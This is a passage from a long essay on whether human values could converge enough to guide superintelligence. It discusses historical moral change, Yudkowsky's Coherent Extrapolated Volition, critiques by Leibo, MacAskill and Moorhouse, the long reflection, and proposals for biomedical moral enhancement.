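Historians and philosophers disagree about whether abolition would have happened anyway. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill drew on Brown's research to argue that it might not have. Brown told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth. The slave trade was flourishing when the campaign against it began, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. He was more cautious in the Asterisk interview, where he denied that abolition was inevitable but did not call it unlikely.

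People who think abolition was likely can point out that industrial economies benefit from educated workers who can change jobs, that the case against slavery is easy to understand, and that enslaved people never stopped resisting. But nineteenth-century cotton mills were very profitable using cotton that enslaved people had picked, which counts against the economic argument. Brown accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. The dispute matters less for a plan with a deadline, because abolition was slow whether or not it was likely.

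Practice still lags behind the law. The International Labour Organization, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or about one in every 290 people worldwide. Few of them are anyone's legal property, so the figure isn't directly comparable with historical slavery, but it shows how much coercion can persist despite a universal ban.

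### Tipping points among states

Abolition of the death penalty has spread faster, though it is far from complete. Amnesty International counted 16 countries that had abolished it for all crimes in 1977 and 113 at the end of 2024, or about two more each year on average. Most of the world's people still live in countries that keep it, including China, India and the United States. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions in 2024, the most since 2015, and that total excludes the thousands it believes China carried out.

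In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explain how such changes spread among governments. Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow in a "norm cascade", often to look respectable or avoid criticism, even if there is little demand at home. In the last stage, officials and professionals take the norm for granted and hardly anyone argues about it.

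Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point for a norm rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are critical to the norm's purpose. Their example is the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which began in 1992. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and around twice as many signed a treaty that December.

Most governments joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines within a few years, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never did. Those three would be the critical states for a halt on superintelligence. Some members also gave up on the ban once they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they were worried about Russia.

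### A quarter of the group

Laboratory evidence suggests that an even smaller minority can sometimes change a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members worked in pairs. Both partners saw a photograph of a face and named it without consulting each other, and they earned money if they chose the same name. Each group eventually settled on one name.

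The experimenters then added people who always used a different name. The old name survived when these people made up less than about 25 percent of the group, but when they reached about 25 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members switched to the new name.

A modest increase in the size of the minority can make other people much more likely to switch. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last twelve partners used. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the twelve did so is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 percent use it, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch. The threshold can vary, and in the researchers' own model it depends on how many past encounters people remember.

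The players in the experiment didn't care what the face was called. They wanted to match their partners, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had switched. Someone who believes that abortion is murder doesn't become indifferent when they learn that most of their neighbours disagree. Moral disputes also tend to have committed minorities on both sides, and people can mostly associate with those who agree with them, whereas the experiment paired people throughout the group. The result applies to matters where people mainly want to do what others do, such as professional standards for publishing research, but it gives little reason to think that a quarter of humanity could convert the rest on a question of ultimate value.

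### Whether past progress predicts agreement

Many people see the end of legal slavery, votes for women and the spread of democracy as signs that humanity is gradually working out what is right. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) accepts that prevailing views on many of these issues have improved, but gives several reasons why this is weak evidence that people will go on to agree.

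People judge the past by modern values, so past changes in values will look like progress whatever direction they took. If another power had industrialised first or won the Second World War, its heirs might now hold different values and see the changes that led to them as progress. The trend towards liberal values may also depend on conditions that won't last. If liberal societies prospered because modern economies needed educated and independent workers, that advantage could disappear once AI does the work.

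Some agreement comes from pressure. In 1890, after a long campaign by the American government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the practice should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This is encouraging for anyone planning a treaty, because the descendants of people who changed their behaviour under duress came to agree sincerely. But it took generations, and the government could have enforced a worse rule in the same way.

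MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people easily overlook moral decline. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Women and enslaved people could protest, strike and argue for themselves, but chickens and people who don't exist yet cannot. A process that relied on victims' own campaigns may therefore fail on the moral questions that remain.

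The philosopher Michael Huemer takes the opposite view in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). He observes that over several centuries, many different societies have moved towards treating people as equals and away from slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this, and he thinks a series of cultural accidents would not have produced such a consistent trend. He argues instead that liberal values are objectively correct and people are slowly discovering them, much as scientists converge on the truth about nature.

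Huemer's argument is hard to dismiss on a scale of centuries. Forethought's essay itself notes that most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. But his argument depends on societies having reached these views fairly independently, which is doubtful in the case of slavery, given British power. The divergence in surveys since 1981 also counts against his argument, although those forty years could be an interruption in a much longer trend. Even if he is right, moral discovery is slow, and he gives no reason to expect it to finish by any particular date.

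MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply a very demanding test, which is whether most people would come to share values precise enough to produce a nearly ideal future, and be motivated to act on them. People could fall far short of that and still agree that nobody should own slaves or build a particular machine.

### What can change in ten years

In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country where women won the vote. Saudi Arabia first let women vote in local elections 122 years later, in 2015. The last legal abolition of slavery came 194 years after the founding of the London society. Venezuela abolished the death penalty in 1863, and more than 160 years later countries are still divided over it. Like the treaties, these are the famous cases, and the typical campaign has presumably had less success.

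Opinion can move faster within a country. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021, far too quickly for generational replacement to explain all of it, so many people must have changed their minds. But this change took 25 years in one rich country with a free press, and over the same decades countries grew further apart in their attitudes toward homosexuality.

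If superintelligence could arrive within ten years, a plan that first needs the world's values to converge would need them to change much faster than in any of these cases. A plan that needs only agreement on action has better precedents. The landmine treaty, for example, came five years after the campaign for it began, although the great powers did not join.

Beliefs about facts can change much faster than values. A halt depends on the factual belief that superintelligence is dangerous, which an accident or a clear experimental result could spread among governments within months. Neither would settle how much weight those governments should give to foreigners, animals or people living a thousand years from now.

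## Whether better reasoning would bring human values together

Since beliefs about facts can change much faster than values, a planner might hope that many disputes about values come from factual disagreements or poor reasoning. On that view, people do not need to agree now, as long as they would agree if they were better informed and thought for longer. CEV is the most fully described plan that relies on this kind of hypothetical agreement.

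### What the system would extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his request but not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

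A superintelligence would treat much harder questions in the same way. It would use a detailed model of human minds to predict what people would want after four changes.

- They would know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They would think faster and better, and so find solutions they now miss.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The Fred he hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, so it isn't part of his volition.
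- They would have "grown up farther together". The prediction would include people's influence on one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

These predictions could go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can predict more precisely. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject the banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would accept box B at once, but a very distant wish would make no sense to him.

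People's wishes cohere where many would strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few would strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.

### When wishes do not cohere

Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Preventing one narrow outcome leaves almost every other future open, so people with very different hopes can accept it, while steering humanity into one rules out everything else. For example, five equal groups of people might each have a different favourite among a hundred possible futures, but all be horrified by the same ten. No future would have more than 20 percent support, yet everyone would block those ten. A cautious system would block them and let people choose among the other ninety.

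Uncertainty about the prediction is also a reason to prefer blocking actions to promoting them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

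One could object that a system that is slow to act favours people who are content with the world as it is, and may leave others to suffer from problems it could have solved. The objection is weaker for the worst problems, such as painful diseases, because nearly everyone would want the system to solve them.

The system would leave options open where humanity's wishes depend on choices it has not yet made. If the whole prediction were too chaotic, the system would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. He would let the system try a few reasonable definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating further, but not keep trying definitions until one produced an answer.

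Partial disagreement therefore limits what CEV would do but does not by itself refute the plan. If people's improved wishes coincided only on preventing extinction and curing disease, the system would do those things and little else. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" for civilisation and would prefer to decide their own future. CEV would fail if people's improved wishes had nothing in common, or too little to justify the danger of building a superintelligence to act on them.

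Yudkowsky began to doubt the rule on blocking before he published. He had come to see the system's main purpose as working out what humanity would want to replace it with, and a strict requirement for agreement might make a bad first design very hard to replace. He kept the rule as an optional feature of the first version. Without it, disagreement would not reliably make the system do less, because a large enough majority could rewrite everything. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80 percent of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20 percent.

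### Yudkowsky's later account

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article, sets out Yudkowsky's later view, which no longer recommends CEV for the first superintelligence. It argues that the goal is too complicated to get right on the first attempt, so developers should start with a system that performs a limited task and gets humanity out of immediate danger. People could agree in advance to pursue CEV after that.

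This makes CEV partly a proposal for agreeing on what to do. Arbital compares it to two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass but are both willing to let experiments settle it. The comparison is limited because an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, while according to the article, two people's extrapolated wishes may still conflict.

Under the later account, the system should ignore matters on which wishes fail to cohere. It would stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If a method of extrapolation found no shared wishes even about survival, the Arbital article would treat this as a fault in the method and send the designers back to reconsider it. That makes it hard for any result to count against CEV, since designers who reject every method that finds disagreement may eventually find one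 that conceals it. The article acknowledges this danger and warns against making a dozen attempts.

A kind of simulated parliament might let minorities get their way on matters they care about intensely. Vegans would not need to control the system to protect animals, because few other people would care much about harming animals. But in 2023 Yudkowsky described a serious problem that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. In one version of the parliament, a random person becomes dictator if the members fail to reach a deal. Suppose that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, that everyone else would create a heaven, and that the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell.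 Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might overlook this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to build CEV.

Another worry is that most people might be selfish even after reflection and might, for example, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it. After a rejection, the system would try again, leaving out whatever parts of people would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

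This safeguard gives a small group a veto over humanity. CEV also needs a rule about whose wishes count before it can extrapolate them. Arbital's version counts everyone now alive equally. A comment on the article lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. CEV cannot settle which rule to use, because each might produce a different answer. Its supporters therefore need some agreement about fairness today.

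### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think CEV and much other work on AI safety rest on an unstated assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom is that rational agents would eventually arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion.

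Leibo and colleagues regard the Axiom of Rational Convergence as optional, like Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's assumption and get a different geometry that is just as consistent. Leibo and colleagues argue that researchers can similarly drop the axiom and still have a workable theory of AI safety.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that better reasoning would bring human values together. Children absorb thousands of rules, and their neighbours punish breaches of the arbitrary ones as well as the vital ones, so adults find it hard to tell which of their own values people elsewhere would share. People may also disagree about what counts as a good reason to change their minds, because some communities trust repeatable experiments most while others defer to scripture or to their elders. Leibo and colleagues also cite research in political psychology suggesting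 that some disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think.

The geometry comparison shows only that a theory can do without the axiom. Whether people would converge is an empirical question, as Leibo and colleagues say. The evidence of lasting disagreement is more relevant, but it comes from people who have had a few decades to think and have never been free of bias. It is good evidence that modest improvements in education won't make people's values converge, but much weaker evidence about the extreme hypothetical conditions in CEV.

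CEV does not assume the axiom in this strong form. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of morality for people to find. He defined CEV by where people's wishes converge and said what should happen if they don't. Someone could reject the axiom completely and still expect eight billion improved people to agree that they don't want machines to exterminate them.

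A better objection, from Leibo and colleagues, is that CEV ranks people's idealised wishes above their actual ones. A devout woman might learn that a better-informed version of herself would lose her faith, and she could reasonably deny that this version speaks for her. The designers would also have to decide what counts as better reasoning, and they would use the standards of their own culture. CEV therefore needs people's idealised wishes to overlap enough to be worth acting on, and that overlap must not depend much on how the designers idealise them.

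### Why more thought might not bring agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, apply a test that demands much more than CEV needs. Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good, and act on it even where it conflicted with their earlier ideals. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

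MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are judgements rather than calculations. According to the essay, there is more hope in compromise between groups than in everyone reaching the same view.

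MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people's present agreement is mostly about means. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose. Some people think a good life consists of pleasure, and others think it consists of getting what you want, but both groups will pay for hospitals. Once technology has cured disease, though, the first group might turn people into beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a disaster.

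The best objection is that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, in which case better information would bring them together. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Smith. He holds that reasonable people could settle most apparent moral disputes by argument, and cites as evidence that past moral debates have tended to end in agreement. The paper considers possible explanations for this tendency that do not require objective moral facts, such as pressure from powerful states in the case of slavery.

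MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could clear up many factual disputes and obvious errors in reasoning, but argue that people could still start from different moral assumptions and think about them in different ways. Better information can also end an agreement. Suppose a priest opposes euthanasia because he thinks life is sacred, and a doctor opposes it because she fears families will pressure patients. If the doctor learns that safeguards prevent this, she will drop her objection and the two will disagree. Nobody knows whether correcting factual errors would remove more moral disagreements than it would expose.

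The essay also argues that reflection may drive people apart. Two people who start from the same spot must be close together after walking 10 metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that people have barely left the starting point. Future people may also alter their own minds or take advice from differently trained AI systems, which would give them many more directions to go in.

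This argument depends on how much reflection resembles a random walk. Suppose a person's views move one random step at a time. Their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps they are about 100 steps away. Now suppose that with each step the person also moves 10 percent of the way back towards some point, because the arguments for it are slightly better. Their typical distance from that point then levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 steps. Even a weak pull towards the same point would therefore keep everyone fairly close together. If each culture had its own point, its members would stay close to one another but not to people from other cultures.

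*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a similar range of possible outcomes when people restate their values in the terms of a better scientific theory. Small details in the restatement could move very similar values far apart, while very different values could come together if they turned out to refer to aspects of the same thing. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats how people's values and moral reasoning work as a question for psychology, which researchers could study without first settling whether morality is objective.

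Yudkowsky partly answers the image of the walkers, because in CEV people grow up together and can influence one another. He also argues that we can expect some agreement because hatreds point in opposite directions and tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But people who influence one another may also agree out of conformity, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they had reasoned well.

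### Truths that may not motivate

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, careful thinkers might come to agree on those claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that moral realism, if true, makes convergence more likely, but they expect the moral truth to be strange and demanding, so people might learn it and not act on it. For example, many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

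Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, so people who found the moral truth would care about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people would then have a reason not to find out, just as someone who wants to keep their money may avoid a lecture on charity. They add that a wise adviser could not easily persuade these people, and compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

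Wealth might solve the problem of weak motivation. A person soon runs out of useful things to buy for themselves, but can keep helping others almost without limit. Someone millions of times richer than people today might therefore spend nearly everything on others, even while caring about them only slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that billionaires don't behave this way. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. Future people might also have selfish desires that never run out, such as a wish to collect galaxies. The figures for billionaires are only weak evidence, since many may give later in life and few have reflected on morality under anything like ideal conditions.

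Weak motivation is less of a problem for CEV, because a machine would act on people's improved wishes for them, but people would still have to let it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would dismiss such reflection as senseless, expect it to change their views little, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. People who dismissed the idea or disliked their idealised selves would have little reason to give power to a machine acting on those selves' wishes.

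### Two people who share a moral theory

If there are no moral truths independent of what people think, nothing external leads them to the same answer. A person could still treat the right values as those they would hold after ideal reflection, but they would also have to choose what ideal reflection is. They would have to decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to care about consistency, and how far to move from their present views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these choices "free parameters" and see no reason why different people would set them all the same way.

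The problem remains even for people who agree on far more than anyone does today. Suppose Maya and Jonas have both become hedonistic utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and suffering matter and that everyone should maximise the total balance of pleasure over suffering. They also agree on all the science. They have 1,000 units of energy to use on two kinds of experience. An hour of simple bliss takes 1 unit, and an hour of a rich experience of love and understanding takes 10. Both think the rich experience is better, but Maya thinks an hour of it contains twice as much pleasure as an hour of bliss, while Jonas thinks it contains fifty times as much.

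| Plan | Hours of bliss | Hours of rich experience | Value to Maya | Value to Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's choice | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jonas's choice | 0 | 100 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Equal split of energy | 500 | 50 | 600 | 3,000 |

Each thinks the other's plan achieves only 20 percent of what was possible. They disagree about only one number, but they fall on opposite sides of 10, the point where the extra pleasure exactly justifies the extra cost. With millions of possible experiences, including some no human has ever had, each might think the other's ideal future wastes nearly all of what was possible.

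A brain scan could measure how strongly various neurons fire in each experience, but Maya and Jonas would still have to agree on which of those measurements is the amount of pleasure. They could also try both experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the view that people who have a good experience can tell directly how good it is. If that view is right, Maya and Jonas might come to agree. But the best experiences may be so alien that neither could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

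Someone might also object that people would set their free parameters in similar ways because human brains are much alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that human nature is far too loose a guide, and that expecting it to lead everyone to the same precise values is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack. Their reply is convincing if the aim is a nearly perfect future, but it matters much less for the limited version of CEV. Maya and Jonas would both forbid torture and cure painful diseases, so a system that acted only on their shared wishes would do both and let them choose their own pleasures.

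Anyone who expects no convergence of values at all has a reason to seek power, since nobody else would create the future they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people should act as if wide convergence is possible, because they can achieve more if it is. In their example, a person with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it a hundredfold. If nobody's values converge, this adds about a millionth of the value that the person would get from controlling everything. If values do converge, they could probably do more good by slightly improving humanity's chances of surviving or flourishing. The argument is much less reassuring about the head of a great power or a leading AI company, who would start with far more than a billionth.

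### What deliberation does to disagreement

Experiments on deliberation can test a small part of the hypothesis. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to mediate in small groups of people in Britain. The system read each member's opinion, drafted a statement that the group might endorse, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. But they discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and people can move closer on a policy because they have learned about its effects, without any change in what they ultimately value.

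List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied events where ordinary citizens received balanced information and discussed an issue. The discussion helped participants agree on what the dispute was about. Afterwards they were more likely to place the options along the same line, for example from the least to the most government spending, even if they preferred different points on it. The effect was larger for issues that had received little public attention, so it may be weakest for the old and bitter disputes that matter most here.

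Moral philosophers have spent longer on questions of ultimate value than almost anyone. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 32 percent of philosophers favoured theories based on duties, 31 percent on the consequences of acts, and 37 percent on good character. Academic philosophy rewards people for finding new grounds for disagreement, and philosophers with different theories often agree about particular cases, but they have not settled on a common theory.

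Expertise may not even make a single person's judgements stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave professional philosophers a set of moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' answers about as much as it affected those of other academics. Encouraging them to pause and consider other ways of describing a case did not reduce the effect. A superintelligence could try every order and compare the results. If a person's extrapolated values still depended on which argument they heard first, that would count as "spread" in Yudkowsky's sense, and a cautious version of CEV would have to leave those questions alone.

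## Plans that would first change people's values

CEV would leave moral reasoning to a machine. The long reflection would have people do it themselves, over centuries or longer, before making irreversible decisions. Moral enhancement would change people's motives directly so they could be trusted with dangerous technology.

### What the long reflection is for

MacAskill's case for the long reflection starts from past mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making errors just as bad, and that spreading them across the galaxy would be a disaster. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, he compares humanity to someone choosing a career, who ought to think for at least a few minutes first. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought is equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life.

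In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the middle stage of a strategy for humanity. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes a passage in which Ord's ultimate aim is a final answer to which future would be best. If there is no true answer, he would accept the one that ideal reflection would lead people to. If they would still disagree, he would accept the best conciliation between their views.

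The long reflection can't make superintelligence safe, because it begins after people have learned to control superintelligent systems. Its purpose is to stop whoever controls those systems from locking in the future too early. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

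Ord guesses that the reflection should last centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in their 2019 research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years. A longer reflection requires a safer world beforehand. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 each year, humanity would have a 97 percent chance of surviving 300 years of reflection but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

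The plan has two requirements. Nobody may take a momentous, irreversible step while the inquiry goes on, and the inquiry has to make progress, since otherwise waiting achieves nothing. People could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Why stopping irreversible change is so hard

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson attacks the demand for restraint. He points out that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that would cost an enormous amount to reverse. For example, millions of separate purchases led to the world's cities being rebuilt around the car, though nobody decided that they should be.

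Governments would have to control how people work, trade and bring up children to prevent all practically irreversible change for centuries, whereas they have to control a few weapons and the people in charge of them to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson concludes that preventing all such change would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few exceptional catastrophes, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

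He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) asks whether humanity could eliminate the great risks without first making the kind of momentous decisions it was supposed to postpone, such as creating a global government. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* reports a similar argument, that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that it makes little sense to treat them as separate stages. Stocker adds that authorities would have to spend thousands of years stopping people from acting in their own interest, and he doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

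A long standstill could damage moral thinking. People learn what is wrong with their ideas partly by living with the results, and a society that forbids large experiments has fewer results to learn from. If the economy also stopped growing, one group could gain only by taking from another, and people would use moral arguments to win disputes over who gets what. Ideas might then spread because they made believers feel good about themselves or opponents feel ashamed. These harms are uncertain. A rich society at peace might argue more honestly than a frightened one, but no society has tried to reason carefully for centuries while halting all other change.

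MichaelA quotes a different objection from Lukas Gloor, who studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. Gloor disagrees with people who argue that humanity should simply make sure it survives and leave moral questions to its wiser descendants. He argues that if careful, compassionate thinkers end up in control, most of the terrible outcomes have already been avoided. In his view, the worst futures are more likely to come from events that get out of hand before anyone has reflected, and a plan to reflect later does not prevent those events.

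### Shorter and looser versions

Ord's version is less rigid than the one Hanson attacks. He wrote that life and progress in most areas would continue, and he offered the Renaissance as a model. People could act before finishing the inquiry, but they would need to be confident of the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that might be irreversible. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch in 2020 that people could join the conversation if they wished, and that many would have other projects. He favours only the binding international rules needed to keep people in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

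Others have loosened the idea further. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) says that some private discussions take seriously a reflection of only weeks, with very fast AI systems doing most of the thinking. It also quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suspects that reflection may never be a distinct period and may continue into the deep future as new questions come up. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as any state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. Such a society might have material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, and institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

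| Version | What people must refrain from | What the inquiry must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill in 2018 | Settling space or committing to one kind of civilisation, for 10,000 years or more | Ideally, a goal that people with different values share |
| Ord | Bold irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries | Confidence in the broad shape of the aim |
| Fast reflection by AI | Irreversible steps, for perhaps a few weeks | Answers good enough to act on, mostly from machines |
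| Cotton-Barratt | Nothing for a fixed period | Answers to each question as it comes up |
| Viatopia | Closing off too many possible futures | A society that can correct its course |

The version that lasts weeks would require almost no restraint, but the inquiry would have to achieve far more. People have no test for a machine's moral philosophy comparable to checking a mathematical proof step by step, and a few weeks would give them little time to come to believe the answers themselves. Cotton-Barratt's version does not require a standstill and allows that people will sometimes act before they know enough. Viatopia does not require a final answer. It is the easiest to support, partly because Forethought has so far given only a provisional list of what it would contain.

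Hanson's objection is very strong against a general ban on irreversible change, but much weaker against a delay in settling other galaxies, which only a few organisations could attempt and others might notice in advance. However, this narrower rule would still allow ordinary change, which in the last three centuries altered what people value by bringing industrial cities, mass schooling and the contraceptive pill. Similar changes during the reflection might settle much of the question before philosophers reached an answer.

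### The argument for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that people as they are now can be trusted to get that far. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they start from the fact that great harm is easier to do than great good. A driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in a minute, but will probably never have the chance to save a dozen people as quickly. Technology makes this worse, and a small group may one day be able to make a disease that kills millions.

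Persson and Savulescu think human morality has not kept up with technology. People care most about those close to them. They feel responsible for harm they cause directly, but much less so for harm they allow or contribute to only slightly, and a thousand victims hardly move them more than ten. Democracy does not solve the problem, because voters share these feelings and are reluctant to make sacrifices for foreigners or people not yet born. Persson and Savulescu also think that moral teaching has achieved far less in 2,500 years than science has.

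They therefore want research into biomedical treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary education. Both traits seem to be partly biological. Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers estimated that genes explained more than 40 percent of the variation in which offers people rejected. But a trait can be heritable without anyone knowing how to change it safely.

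Persson and Savulescu make a good case that better motives would help, but a weaker one that humanity can't manage without them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, succeeded without people first becoming more altruistic.

### Whom to treat, and who would decide

Making a majority of voters somewhat more generous might be enough to address climate change. But if one person could use a weapon to destroy civilisation, a treatment that worked on 90 percent of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people would still leave 800. A voluntary programme would do worse, because people who want to kill millions are unlikely to volunteer.

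With superintelligence, the people whose values would need to change might be only a few thousand researchers, executives and officials. But the danger may come from their honest mistakes rather than from malice. Such mistakes cause the unilateralist's curse, and better motives don't correct them. A kinder developer may even launch an unsafe system sooner, because she cares more about the patients it could cure.

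Genetic changes would also take too long for a technology that could arrive within ten years. A child born in 2027 would not turn twenty until 2047.

Someone would also have to choose the treatment, and that person would have the same moral defects as everyone else, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledge. Democratic control would help to prevent abuse, but by their own account voters have these defects too.

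People don't even agree on what counts as an improvement in values. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) found that citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several and less likely to reject unfair offers of money. A follower of Kant might welcome the first change, while a utilitarian might think it made the volunteers morally worse. The second change could be seen as forgiveness or as a weaker sense of justice. A government would have to take a side in these disputes before using such a drug to change people's values.

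### The freedom to do wrong

The bioethicist John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God makes people able to stand but "free to fall". Harris also thinks that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs, such as those behind racism, and that the right remedy is education and better reasoning.

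Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment could make people more sympathetic without making wrongdoing impossible. Some people are already kinder than others by nature, and nobody thinks they are less free. Persson and Savulescu also argue that freedom is not the only thing that matters. They imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. People would lose the freedom to murder, but the two think the lives saved could justify that loss.

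Their first reply works for a mild treatment but creates a problem for their larger argument, because a treatment that leaves people free to do wrong would also leave some of them free to cause a catastrophe. One strong enough to rule that out would be close to what Harris fears.

### What the drugs do

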